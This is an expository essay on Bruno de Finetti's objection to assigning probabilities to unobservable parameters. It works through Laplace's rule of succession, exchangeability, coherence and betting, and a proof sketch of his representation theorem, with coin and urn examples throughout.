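# De Finetti's objection to probabilities for unobservable parameters, and whether predictions can replace priors

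## What are parameters, priors and predictions?

Bayesian statistics uses probability to express how much someone knows about something uncertain, and conditional probability to work out how new evidence should change that knowledge. The textbook procedure starts with an unknown quantity that nobody can observe, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. The statistician gives that quantity a probability distribution, updates the distribution with data, and only then makes predictions. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought this order was wrong. For him, a probability was one person's degree of belief about something that observation could settle, and an unknown chance was at most a convenient step in predicting future observations from past ones.

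De Finetti was born in Innsbruck in 1906 to Italian parents, worked as an actuary for the insurer Assicurazioni Generali in Trieste, and later became professor of probability theory in Rome (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996, *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*). He died in 1985. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, credits him and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey with independently discovering the degree-of-belief account of probability in the late 1920s.

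### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin that may be bent lands heads in seven of its first ten tosses. What is the probability that the eleventh toss lands heads?

The eleventh toss is an *observable*, because someone can toss the coin and see how it lands. The coin's chance of heads, written p, can't be observed this way. On one common reading, p is a limiting frequency, the value that the proportion of heads would approach if the tossing never ended. On others, it is a physical tendency of the coin. On any of these readings, a finite number of tosses can't determine p exactly. Even after ten million tosses, p could be slightly above or below the proportion of heads so far. Statisticians call such an unobserved quantity a *parameter* when each of its possible values specifies one distribution for the data. Here, each value of p between 0 and 1 specifies a distribution in which the tosses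 are independent and each lands heads with probability p.

For a given p, the probability of the ten results in their observed order is p⁷(1 − p)³, with one factor of p for each head and one factor of 1 − p for each tail. This expression, read as a function of p with the data fixed, is the *likelihood*. It is about 0.0022 at p = 0.7, 0.0010 at p = 0.5 and 0.0005 at p = 0.9, so these results are a little more than twice as probable with a coin that has a 0.7 chance of heads as with a fair coin.

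The likelihood ranks the values of p by how well each accounts for the data, but it does not yet give any of them a probability. For that the statistician needs a distribution over p from before the tosses, the *prior*. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly from 0 to 1. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it in 1774, as Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, note. Bayes' theorem then says to multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale the product so that the total probability is 1. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution over p once the data are in. For the coin its density is

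1320 × p⁷(1 − p)³,

a hump with its top at 0.7 and its longer tail on the left.

One more step leads back to something observable. For any given p, the next toss lands heads with probability p; since p is unknown, the statistician averages it over the posterior:

∫ p × 1320 p⁷(1 − p)³ dp = 1320/1980 = 2/3.

The two probabilities, 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails, make up the *predictive distribution* of the eleventh toss, that is, the distribution of a future observation given the past ones.

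Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, contrast averaging over the posterior with standard non-Bayesian prediction, which estimates the parameter and plugs the estimate into the model. If the estimate is the observed proportion of heads, the plug-in forecast for the eleventh toss is 0.7, close to the 2/3 from averaging. The forecasts differ more after a single toss that lands heads, when the plug-in method gives heads a probability of 1 and averaging again gives 2/3.

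The choice of prior matters too, mostly when data are scarce. Someone who had already seen the same coin give 49 heads and 49 tails would start the ten new tosses with a prior concentrated around one half. Seven heads would then move her forecast only to 57/110, or about 0.52.

### The same number without p

With a uniform prior and s heads in n tosses, the average over the posterior always works out to

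(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, and for the coin it gives (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 2/3. Laplace derived it by integrating over p, but a person could also adopt it directly. She would start at 1/2, count the heads and the tosses, and after each toss divide the number of heads plus one by the number of tosses plus two. The formula doesn't contain p, and she could use it without knowing what a prior is.

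The agreement extends well beyond the eleventh toss. The formula is a *predictive rule*: it supplies a forecast of the next toss after every possible past, and such forecasts multiply together into probabilities for whole sequences. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, works out a case that amounts to heads, tails, heads, heads:

1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20.

Averaging p³(1 − p) over the uniform prior also gives 1/20, and the two methods agree for every sequence of every length. Someone who reasons from a uniform prior and someone who knows only the formula would therefore quote identical odds on any bet about any number of tosses, so no one could tell from their bets which of them used the prior.

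The rule can also be derived without an unobservable chance. In 1918 the English philosopher C. D. Broad considered an urn with a finite but unknown number of balls, each black or white, and assumed that every possible proportion of black balls was equally probable. He found that if the first m balls drawn without replacement are all black, the next is black with probability (m + 1)/(m + 2), whatever the size of the urn. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had already published the result in 1799, including for draws of mixed colours. The proportion of black balls in the urn replaces p, and anyone who empties the urn can count it. Zabell shows that the answer matches Laplace's because the two set-ups give the same probability to every sequence of draws that the urn is large enough to supply.

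The rule has often been ridiculed, largely because of Laplace's own example. He put the beginning of history 5,000 years back, counted 1,826,213 sunrises since then, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. Critics usually leave out his next remark, that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. The rule suits someone whose only evidence is the repetitions themselves.

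Someone who forecasts ten tosses by (s + 1)/(n + 2) gives every number of heads from zero to ten the same probability, 1/11. Ten heads in a row is as probable as five heads and five tails in any order. Someone sure that the coin is fair would give ten heads a probability of 1/1024. Using the formula therefore commits the forecaster to the same strong opinion as a uniform prior on p, expressed in terms of how many heads to expect.

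A different prior opinion leads to a different prediction rule. Under Laplace's rule, a run of heads is certain to end eventually. After ten heads in ten tosses, the probability that the next eleven are all heads is 1/2, and it approaches zero as the further run gets longer. Wagenmakers and colleagues reconstruct an alternative from a 1932 paper by the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane. For the coin, it puts half of the prior probability on the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads and spreads the other half evenly over p. Under this alternative, after ten heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 143/144, compared with 11/12 under Laplace's rule, and the probability of eleven more heads is 23/24 instead of 1/2.

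A single tail refutes the always-heads hypothesis, however, and from then on the two rules give the same forecasts. After seven heads in ten tosses, Haldane's prior also gives 2/3. The forecast for one toss therefore doesn't determine which prior the person holds. To tell the two priors apart, one would have to ask what the person would have predicted after other results, in particular after ten heads.

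### Exchangeable but not independent

Under both the rule and the uniform prior, each side has probability 1/2 on the first toss, and whichever side comes up has probability 2/3 on the second.

| First and second toss | Forecasts multiplied | Probability | Same for a coin known to be fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 1/2 × 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| HT | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| TH | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
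| TT | 1/2 × 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Under Laplace's rule, heads followed by tails is as probable as tails followed by heads. Observations are *exchangeable* when reordering any list of results leaves its joint probability unchanged. Laplace's rule has this property because reordering the results only reorders the numerators being multiplied. In any record of seven heads and three tails, the heads contribute the numerators 1 to 7, the tails contribute 1 to 3, and the denominators run from 2 to 11. Every such record therefore has probability (7! × 3!)/11! = 1/1320, which is where the 1320 in the posterior came from.

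Exchangeability is a substantive judgement, and it can be wrong. For a beginner practising free throws at basketball, a miss followed by a hit is more probable than a hit followed by a miss, because the beginner improves. Someone who calls the tosses of a coin exchangeable judges that, unlike with the free throws, the position of a result in the record carries no information.

The tosses in the table are exchangeable but not independent. Each toss alone lands heads with probability 1/2. Independence would therefore give two heads a probability of 1/4, but the table gives 1/3. Fortini and Petrone explain that the dependence is in the observer's probabilities rather than physical, because each result carries information about the others. The tosses are independent *given* p, but an observer who does not know p takes a first head as a sign that p is probably high, and so raises the forecast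 for the second toss.

Without that dependence, no learning can occur. Independence means that the probability of the next result given all the earlier ones equals its probability without them. A person who holds the tosses to be independent, each with probability 1/2 of heads, must still forecast 1/2 after seven heads in ten tosses, and after 700 heads in 1,000. That makes sense for someone who was certain from the start that the coin is fair, but anyone else would be ignoring the data. So a Bayesian who samples at random from a population, and does not already know its make-up, does not treat the observations as independent, though beginners' courses often describe random samples that way. Such a person would naturally judge the observations to be exchangeable.

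Fortini and Petrone give an example in which the mathematics is easy to misread. Someone draws balls from an urn of unknown composition, putting each ball back, and judges the draws exchangeable. Her probabilities are the same as if somebody had first picked the urn's composition at random from a prior and the drawing had begun afterwards. But nobody picked it at random; the composition was fixed all along, and she did not know it. The prior describes her information about the composition. Likewise, the uniform prior for the coin describes someone's information about p, which nobody drew from that distribution.

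A uniform prior on the coin's parameter p and the formula (s + 1)/(n + 2) yield the same predictions for every sequence of tosses. A statistician who thinks chances are real features of coins will treat p as basic, the prior as a record of what is known about p, and the formula as a consequence. De Finetti started instead from judgements about the tosses, above all that they are exchangeable. His representation theorem derives a parameter and its prior from that judgement when the sequence of tosses is infinite.

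The answer matters in practice because someone has to turn an expert's knowledge into a probability distribution before a Bayesian analysis can start. They do this by asking the expert questions, a process called *elicitation*. Questions about a quantity that no one will ever observe are hard to answer, and the answers can't be checked. If predictions are basic, it might be enough to ask the expert for forecasts. Fortini and Petrone describe specifying predictions directly as a form of "Bayesian learning without the prior", but they add that it may still involve an implicit model and prior. It remains to be seen whether this approach removes the parameter and its prior or only leaves them unstated.

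## Why did de Finetti object to probabilities for unobservable parameters?

De Finetti argued that a statement such as "the coin's chance of heads is probably about 0.7" has no content beyond what it implies about tosses. If two people quote the same odds on every finite run of tosses but disagree about whether the coin has a chance of heads at all, he thought their disagreement had no content. His argument starts from what a probability is and what a bet requires. He formed this view in the late 1920s and largely kept to it for the rest of his career (Elliot 2019, *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*).

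### Probability as a price

In *Probabilism*, an essay first published in Italian in 1931, de Finetti (1989) started from ordinary speech. Someone who calls an event very probable means that she would be surprised if it didn't happen. The number she attaches to it expresses her state of mind, and no experience can prove it right or wrong. If she gives heads a probability of 2/3 and the coin lands tails, she has not made a mistake.

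De Finetti measured a person's degree of belief by the bets she would accept. For example, a ticket might pay €1 if the eleventh toss lands heads and nothing otherwise. Her probability of heads is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is 67 cents, her probability is about 2/3.

A person may set any single price as she likes, but her prices must be consistent with one another. In de Finetti's example, a numerologist gives the number 7 a probability of 9/10 of coming up in a lottery draw and the number 39 a probability of 8/10. To be consistent, he must give a probability of at least 7/10 to both coming up. If he prices a ticket on the pair at only 50 cents, an opponent can sell him a ticket on 7 for 90 cents and a ticket on 39 for 80 cents, and buy a ticket on the pair from him for 50 cents, leaving him €1.20 down before the draw.

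| Numbers that come up | He collects | He pays out on the pair | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 39 | €2 | €1 | −€0.20 |
| Only one of them | €1 | €0 | −€0.20 |
| Neither | €0 | €0 | −€1.20 |

He loses at least 20 cents whatever happens. If the pair were priced at 70 cents, he would break even on the same trades if either number came up, so he would no longer be certain to lose. Prices are *coherent* when no combination of bets at those prices is certain to lose money. Prices are coherent if and only if they obey the basic rules of probability, a result Elliot uses to explain how a mathematical theory can apply to a feeling of uncertainty.

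Coherence doesn't require the numerologist to change his mind about the number 7. De Finetti agreed that the man was crazy but would not say he was in error, just as he would not say that someone who finds castor oil delicious is in error. Many philosophers find coherence too lax a standard. Alan Hájek, whom Berkovitz quotes in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, objects that it permits states of belief "that we would normally call crazy".

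### Why nobody can settle a bet on an unknown chance

A betting ticket has value only if the parties can tell when it pays. The event doesn't have to be random or in the future. De Finetti made this point in the preface to the 1974 English edition of his *Theory of Probability*, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reproduces in part. Someone can assign probabilities to the 2,001st to 3,000th decimal digits of π because she is uncertain about them, even though anyone could look them up.

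Now suppose a ticket pays €1 if the coin's chance of heads, p, lies between 0.6 and 0.7. No one will ever be able to say whether its holder has won. The parties could agree to toss the coin a million times and use the proportion of heads, but that would be a different bet, because the proportion need not equal p.

In 1931, de Finetti answered the objection that a chance p can be adequately tested because the proportion almost always comes close to p in a long run of tosses. No number of tosses guarantees that the proportion will lie within a given distance of p. The theory implies only that it very probably will, which is itself a statement of probability. So anyone who wants to use the long run to give probability an objective meaning must already understand probability.

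Letting the tosses go on for ever makes the problem worse. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, criticised Richard von Mises and Erich Kamke, who had defined a probability as a limiting frequency. He argued that people can check the frequency in a finite number of trials, but the limit is an imaginary event that nobody can check. The limit also has no bearing on the trials anyone cares about, because changing the first billion results would not change it. He gave the example of a list of a country's newborns, in order of birth, that records which of them survive their first year. If infant mortality keeps falling towards zero, the limiting frequency of deaths is zero, yet no insurer could ignore the many deaths along the way.

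On this view, only conditions on finitely many observations can have concrete probabilities. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much such conditions can express. Under that rule, before any tosses, every possible number of heads in a run is equally probable, so someone who uses it can price a ticket on the proportion of heads falling between 0.6 and 0.7 inclusive. The price is 2/11 (about 0.18) for ten tosses, 11/101 (about 0.109) for a hundred, and 101/1001 (about 0.101) for a thousand. The prices approach 0.1, the probability that a uniform prior gives to p lying between 0.6 and 0.7.

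De Finetti described this relation in general terms in 1931. He wrote that the usual method treats the limit of such probabilities as the probability of a hypothesis about an unknown chance. He accepted the limit as mathematics but denied that any such hypothesis existed. His distrust of infinite constructions extended to countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Most textbooks adopt this rule as an axiom, but de Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, called it unjustified and even untenable.

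He also had an objection that doesn't depend on settling bets. If a probability is a person's own degree of belief, an unknown probability would be a belief she doesn't know she has. De Finetti (1951) wrote in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* that prior probabilities, understood as one's own beliefs, can't be unknown to oneself. They can be vague, though, and in *Probabilism* he compared a person's opinion to a blurred region that mathematicians replace with a point for convenience. But vagueness about whether one's probability is 0.6 or 0.7 is different from ignorance of a number that exists independently of one's beliefs.

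People feel a difference between knowing that a chance is 1/2 and having no idea what it is. De Finetti took this feeling seriously and explained it with urns. One urn holds equal numbers of white and black balls. In another, one colour is twice as common as the other, and the observer thinks white and black are equally likely to be the more common colour. For both urns, her probability that the first ball is white is 1/2, but that opinion is more stable for the first urn. Suppose that the first ball is white and she puts it back. Her probability of white on the next draw stays at 1/2 for the first urn but rises to 5/9 for the second. Her opinions about draws therefore contain the difference that people describe as knowing or not knowing the chance, so she doesn't need a probability of a probability.

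The same shift of attention gave de Finetti a new account of learning from frequencies. Suppose a coin has landed heads in about half of a long run of tosses, and a person expects about half heads in the next run. On his account, she expects this because of what she has seen. Her reason, if she wants one, is another of her opinions, that the tosses are exchangeable. The usual calculations follow from that opinion by his representation theorem. His account leaves out the usual middle step, in which the record makes the hypothesis p = 1/2 likely and that hypothesis supports the forecast.

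### What he called metaphysical

De Finetti applied the words "metaphysical" and "meaningless" mainly to objective probability. In *Probabilism*, the "metaphysical entity" he rejected was a probability that exists on its own and on which the occurrence of events somehow depends. He wrote there that the sentence "the probability is equal to a given number p" states no fact. It is neither true nor false, so it can't be a hypothesis that evidence makes more or less reliable. He also wanted to remove from statistics the "metaphysical apparatus" of constant but unknown probabilities. Of these remarks, the last is the closest to a judgment about parameters, because the coin's p is such a probability.

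De Finetti's best-known slogan, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", comes from the 1974 preface. The passage in Bayesian Spectacles shows that it too is about objective probability, which he listed alongside phlogiston, the cosmic ether, fairies and witches. On his account, the only probabilities that exist are degrees of belief.

De Finetti does not condemn parameters in general in any of these passages, so "parameters are metaphysical" is too broad a summary of his position. The number of faulty bulbs in an unopened crate, for example, can be a parameter in a statistical model, and a person can have a probability for each possible number because the crate could be opened and the faulty bulbs counted. In the 1974 paper, he credited the statistician H. V. Roberts with the general proposal, made in 1965, to concentrate on predictive distributions. He said that his own aim had been the same, though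 restricted to the exchangeable case.

### Two urns with the same probabilities

The 1974 paper contains his clearest example of the distinction between observable and unobservable quantities. Imagine 1,000,001 urns, each holding a million balls. The first has no white balls, the second has one, and so on up to the last, in which every ball is white. Someone picks an urn at random, seals it, and draws balls from it one at a time, putting each one back. After m white balls in n draws, the probability that the next ball is white is very nearly (m + 1)/(n + 2), which is again Laplace's rule.

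The other set-up is an urn scheme due to the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball, and after each draw the person returns the ball along with another of the same colour. After ten draws, seven of them white, the urn holds twelve balls, eight of them white, so the probability of white on the next draw is 8/12. In general, after n draws, m of them white, the probability is exactly (m + 1)/(n + 2). The two set-ups give the same probability to every sequence of draws, apart from a tiny error that comes from using a million balls in the first set-up instead of a continuous range.

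De Finetti nevertheless saw an essential difference between the two urns. The sealed urn contains an actual proportion of white balls, which one could check if looking inside weren't forbidden. Pólya's urn has no fixed proportion. The mathematics allows a person to reason as if the draws came from a hidden urn of constant composition, but that composition would have to equal the limit that the real urn's composition approaches as the urn grows without end. He called such a parameter a "mythical" pseudo-entity and compared it unfavourably with an old picture of the Fates, who drew a ball each year to decide whether each person would live or die. He added that, long before the limit, the urn would need more balls than there are atoms in the world.

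So the same formula, with the same prior on the same parameter, can concern a fact for the sealed urn and a fiction for Pólya's urn. A bet on the proportion of white balls in the sealed urn makes sense because that proportion can be observed. Pólya's urn has no corresponding proportion to observe, so only predictions about the draws matter.

### His defence of priors

Earlier in the same paper, de Finetti defended prior probabilities for hypotheses against statisticians who refused to use them. Frequentists interpret probability as frequency in repeated trials. They object that a parameter is an unknown constant, so there is no frequency with which it takes each value.

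De Finetti's reply relied on a result by Abraham Wald, who had worked from an objectivist point of view. A decision rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. Wald showed that the admissible rules are those that maximise expected utility for some set of prior probabilities. Frequentists therefore either act as though they had a prior or use an inadmissible rule. De Finetti borrowed the statistician Jerome Cornfield's remark that inadmissible rules are an "extravagant price" for a philosophical position.

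This is surprising from someone who had written that "the probability is p" could not be a hypothesis. De Finetti evidently noticed the difficulty, because when he mentions probabilities for "hypotheses" in this argument, he adds a footnote referring to the later sections on the two urns and exchangeability. The two positions are reasonably consistent when someone could find out whether the hypothesis is true, as in several of his examples, such as whether snow has blocked a mountain pass.

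They fit less well for the coin's chance of heads, p. Wald's definition compares two rules under each possible value of the parameter. If no fact corresponds to any of these values, a rule that does better under all of them has no advantage that anyone could identify by checking which value was true. To use the argument consistently, de Finetti would have to restate it in terms of gains and losses on observable outcomes, as the betting argument for coherence already does. A person can then only reason "as if" p existed, using p and a prior on it to work out her forecasts without believing that it is real.

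His other reservation was about how statisticians choose priors in practice. De Finetti separated the *Bayesian standpoint* from *Bayesian techniques*. The standpoint is the view that a person's opinions should be coherent and that she should revise them by Bayes' theorem when she learns something. Applying it often requires no calculation, as when a traveller worries less about snow after hearing that the local authority now clears the pass. The techniques are the mathematical tools, including ready-made models and standard priors. He thought the standpoint almost self-evident, and in *Bayesian Statistical Inference* (1977) he disliked the name "Bayesian induction" because it suggested that there were other acceptable kinds. But he trusted the techniques no more than any other ad hoc recipe when the prior was chosen for mathematical convenience.

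A uniform prior still expresses an opinion, and that opinion depends on how the statistician writes the parameter. If the prior is uniform over p, the probability that p is below 1/2 is 1/2, but if it is uniform over p², that probability is 1/4. De Finetti made the point in 1951 with the example of a thermometer. Someone who doesn't know the temperature doesn't therefore believe that it is zero, and zero Celsius isn't the same temperature as zero Fahrenheit.

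Convenient priors can also conflict with one another. If a statistician uses different priors for two decisions about the same hypotheses, each decision may be admissible on its own while the two together are not. De Finetti allowed simple distributions as approximations if they roughly matched the person's real opinion, and he suggested checking this by looking at what they implied. One test, which he took from I. J. Good and L. J. Savage, applies when someone claims an extraordinary gift. The person judging the claim is asked how many successes in a row would raise its probability to one half, rather than how probable it is. Suppose the claimant says that she can call every toss of a fair coin, and the answer is ten. Each correct call doubles the odds in her favour, so they must have started at 1 to 1,024.

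### How clear is the line?

The objection depends on separating what observation could settle from what it couldn't, so it matters what "could" means. The composition of the sealed urn counts as observable because someone could open it. It is less clear whether it still counts if somebody burns the urn unopened. The next thousand billion tosses of a coin are finite in number, so by the standard of the 1933 paper a person can have a probability for the proportion of heads among them, but nobody is going to toss a coin that often. A bet on that proportion is legitimate if "could" means what is possible in principle, but as pointless as a bet on p if it means what people can actually do.

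In a 1972 passage that Berkovitz quotes, de Finetti required only that the experiments giving probability its meaning be "conceptually feasible". This keeps a sharp distinction between finite frequencies and their limits. But many of the bets it permits would never be settled in practice, so the distinction no longer matches what people can win or lose. Physical constants are also a difficult case, because measurements narrow them down without ever fixing them exactly.

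Degrees of belief pose a similar problem, because other people can't observe them either. As Berkovitz notes, de Finetti wrote in *Theory of Probability* that opinions are not directly observable, and he used a person's decisions to test them. Someone who believes in chances might argue that if decisions can be indirect evidence of a belief, frequencies can be indirect evidence of a chance. De Finetti's best reply is probably that a person knows her own opinion by reflection, however roughly, while nobody has such access to the coin's p. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the objection depend on introspection instead of on what a bystander could observe.

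### Does the objection need verificationism?

The word "meaningless" reflects the principle, which De Finetti (1937) held in *La prévision* (known in English as "Foresight"), that a notion has no meaning until people know how to verify statements that use it. Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, sees a strong form of pragmatism throughout de Finetti's life. Principles like de Finetti's are usually called verificationism, and they were common among philosophers of science in the 1920s and 1930s. Elliot observes that the focus on verifiable concepts has since faded from philosophy more broadly, and that operationalism, which ties the meaning of a concept to the procedure for measuring it, seems to have faded too.

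One reason to give up the principle is that it excludes so much. A law of nature covers endlessly many cases, so no finite set of observations can verify it, and a rule that makes limiting frequencies meaningless may make laws meaningless too. De Finetti accepted this in 1931. He wrote that it was meaningless to call natural laws true, though they kept their practical value for forecasting. Few people who object to priors on parameters would want to accept that conclusion.

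De Finetti didn't think that readers had to share his wider philosophy to accept his view of probability. Towards the end of *Probabilism* he imagined a reader who still believes in an external world governed by laws and accepts the rest of his account only for probability. In the 1974 preface, as Bayesian Spectacles shows, he said that his view wasn't tied to any particular philosophical position. This is true of one version of his argument, which needs no theory of meaning. A probability for p makes no difference to any bet that anyone can settle, except through the predictions it implies. But this shows only that beliefs about p add nothing to those predictions when betting. The statement "p lies between 0.6 and 0.7" might still be true or false, and might still explain why the coin behaves as it does.

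Berkovitz defends the position differently, by reading de Finetti as an instrumentalist, for whom probabilities are tools for coping with uncertainty and do not describe anything in the world. On the common reading, de Finetti defined probability as betting behaviour, so his view has the problems of behaviourism. Berkovitz replies that the bets only measure a degree of belief the person already has. De Finetti worried that people don't value money in proportion to its amount, and that a person facing a bookmaker may have reasons to hide her real opinion. Neither worry would make sense if the betting price were the probability by definition. Berkovitz also replies to Hájek's complaint about crazy beliefs by arguing that de Finetti expected people to reason rigorously from all their information, though this reply doesn't make rigour a further mathematical rule.

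On this reading, de Finetti restricts probability to verifiable events because of what probability is for. Berkovitz says that almost all other interpreters have overlooked this restriction, and argues that an instrumentalist account of coherence gives a reason for it. This is plausible for bets, because the price of a ticket that can never pay out can't help anyone make a decision. A theory meant to guide decisions can therefore leave out that price without calling the ticket's terms meaningless.

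An instrumentalist, however, also has to judge p by its usefulness. If a parameter and its prior help her arrive at coherent forecasts, she has no reason to avoid them, as long as she doesn't take them for a description of the coin. De Finetti comes close to this view in his 1974 treatment of Pólya's urn, and Berkovitz concentrates on the later writings. But in 1931 de Finetti made the stronger claim that a hypothesis about the value of p is neither true nor false. The usefulness of probabilities can't establish that, so he still needs the theory of meaning that most philosophers have given up.

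## What does the representation theorem prove?

A person can judge an infinite sequence of coin tosses exchangeable without having any opinion about an unknown chance of heads. De Finetti proved that her probabilities for the tosses are the same as those of someone who believes in such a chance, has a prior over it and treats the tosses as independent given its value. Her probabilities determine that prior, so she can't choose it separately.

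### The theorem for yes-or-no events

Let X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on stand for the results of the tosses, with the value 1 for heads and 0 for tails. An infinite sequence is exchangeable when every finite stretch of it is exchangeable. Take any possible record x₁, …, xₙ of the first n tosses, and let s be the number of heads in it. If the infinite sequence is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every record,

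P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(p).

The left side is the person's probability for the record. On the right, pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ is what the probability of the record would be if the tosses were independent and each landed heads with probability p. The integral averages this quantity over values of p from 0 to 1, weighted by μ, the *mixing distribution*. The weight may be spread smoothly, as in Laplace's uniform prior, or partly concentrated on single values, as in Haldane's prior with half its probability on p = 1.

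The converse is easy to prove. The right side depends on the record only through n and s, so reordering the results doesn't change it, and every such mixture is therefore exchangeable. So an opinion about an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when it can be written as a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences.

The French mathematician Jules Haag partly anticipated de Finetti. He defined exchangeable events at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Toronto in 1924 and published an incomplete proof of the theorem in 1928, as Cifarelli and Regazzini report. De Finetti worked independently of Haag and presented a rigorous version at the next congress, in Bologna in 1928. His paper, translated into English as de Finetti (2015), already contains the mixture formula and Laplace's rule of succession. De Finetti called such events "equivalent"; either George Pólya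 or Maurice Fréchet later introduced the word "exchangeable".

### From an urn to an unknown chance

De Finetti's original proof used Fourier methods. A proof that is easier to follow starts from an urn. Cifarelli and Regazzini trace it to the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin, who published it in 1932, and de Finetti adopted it in 1937. Mundici works through the counting in full in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (2021).

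Suppose somebody tells the person that N tosses, where N is larger than n, gave K heads in total, but doesn't tell her the order. There are C(N, K) ways to place K heads among N tosses, and all of them are equally probable for her because she judges the tosses exchangeable. With seven heads in ten tosses, there are 120 orders, and each has probability 1/120.

She is therefore in the same position as someone drawing tickets from an urn. The urn holds N tickets, K of them marked "heads", and she draws them one at a time without putting any back. For a particular record of n tosses with s heads, the probability is

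C(N − n, K − s) / C(N, K),

because the other K − s heads can fall anywhere among the remaining N − n tosses. Given seven heads in ten, for example, heads followed by tails has probability C(8, 6)/C(10, 7) = 28/120, or about 0.233. Multiplying 7/10 by 3/9 gives the same answer. Probabilities of this kind, for draws without replacement, are called *hypergeometric*.

In fact she doesn't know K, so she averages over its possible values:

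P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = Σ P(K heads in N tosses) × C(N − n, K − s) / C(N, K),

where the sum runs over every K compatible with the record. This equation is exact. It also refers only to observables, since anyone who watches N tosses can count the heads.

If n stays fixed while N grows, removing n tickets changes the urn's composition less and less. If 70% of the tickets are marked "heads", the probability of drawing heads and then tails is 0.2333 with ten tickets, 0.2121 with a hundred and 0.2102 with a thousand. It approaches 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the probability when you put each ticket back before drawing again.

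The proof needs this approximation to hold for all values of K at once. It does, because drawing with replacement differs from drawing without it only when the same ticket comes up twice. Among n draws there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the two draws in a pair pick the same ticket with probability 1/N. So the probability of any repeat is at most n(n − 1)/2N, and the probability of any event differs between the two methods by at most that much. For ten draws from a million tickets, this bound is 0.000045, whatever proportion of the tickets are marked "heads".

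Let f be the proportion of heads in the N tosses, K/N. If the record is drawn with replacement, its probability is fˢ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The person's probability for the record is therefore the average of fˢ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ˢ over her distribution for f, apart from an error that vanishes as N grows. This is already the mixture formula, with the observable proportion f in place of p.

It remains to show that her distribution for f settles down as N increases. Consider records that consist entirely of heads. For these, the argument so far shows that the average of fᵏ approaches her probability that the first k tosses all land heads, for every k. Such averages of powers are the *moments* of a distribution. When distributions lie between 0 and 1 and all their moments converge, the distributions themselves converge, and the limit is μ. Since fˢ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ˢ multiplies out into a combination of powers of f, its average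 converges too, to the integral in the theorem. Her probability for the record never depended on N, so it must equal that integral. (Mundici reaches μ differently, from the fact that any sequence of distributions on this interval contains a convergent subsequence.)

Laplace's rule provides a check. Since the rule makes every number of heads equally probable, its user's distribution for f puts equal weight on N + 1 evenly spaced values, and as N grows it becomes the uniform distribution. With μ uniform, the theorem's formula gives

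- two heads: ∫ p² dp = 1/3;
- heads then tails, or tails then heads: ∫ p(1 − p) dp = 1/6;
- two tails: ∫ (1 − p)² dp = 1/3.

These are the entries in the two-toss table obtained earlier by multiplying forecasts. The exact urn equation gives 1/6 for heads then tails at any N. Calculating as if she put the tickets back gives approximations of 0.15 for N = 10, 0.165 for N = 100 and 0.1665 for N = 1,000.

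### Why there is only one mixing distribution

The probabilities of runs of heads also show why μ is unique. By the theorem, the probability that the first k tosses all land heads is ∫ pᵏ dμ(p), the k-th moment of μ. De Finetti had this relation in the Bologna paper. No two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 have all the same moments, so the person's probabilities for runs of heads of every length determine μ. For a user of Laplace's rule, these probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which are the moments of the uniform distribution, so μ is uniform.

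So if two people have different mixing distributions, they would quote different odds on some finite run of tosses, though they may agree on shorter runs. Suppose one person spreads her probability uniformly over every possible chance of heads, while the other puts half his probability on p = 0.211 and half on p = 0.789 (more exactly, on 1/2 plus or minus 1/√12). They agree on the probability of every record of one, two or three tosses. They first disagree over four tosses, where four heads in a row has probability 1/5 for the first person and 7/36, or about 0.194, for the second.

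The mixing distribution is therefore unique for someone who has a probability for every finite record. If a person has answered only a few questions about short runs, many mixing distributions will usually fit her answers, which makes it hard in practice to recover a prior from her predictions.

### Forecasts and frequencies approach the same limit

A companion result shows that as the tosses continue, the proportion of heads and the forecast for the next toss approach the same limit with probability one. Before any tosses, the person's probability distribution for that limit is μ.

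Under Laplace's rule, the forecast after s heads in n tosses is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Simple algebra shows that this forecast never differs from the observed proportion s/n by more than 1/(n + 2), so the gap between them must shrink toward zero as n grows. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecast is about 0.6996 and the proportion is 0.7.

For other exchangeable opinions, the reason is more general. Her forecast for the next toss is her expected value for the limiting proportion, given the results so far. As she sees more tosses, she can estimate that proportion more precisely, and her expected value approaches it. Her forecast may change after each toss, but the average change she expects is zero. For example, after 7 heads in 10 tosses, a user of Laplace's rule forecasts 2/3. Her next forecast will be 9/13 if the coin lands heads, which has probability 2/3 for her, and 8/13 if it lands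 tails, which has probability 1/3. The weighted average of the two is again 2/3. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*, and a martingale that stays between fixed bounds, as her forecasts do between 0 and 1, converges with probability one.

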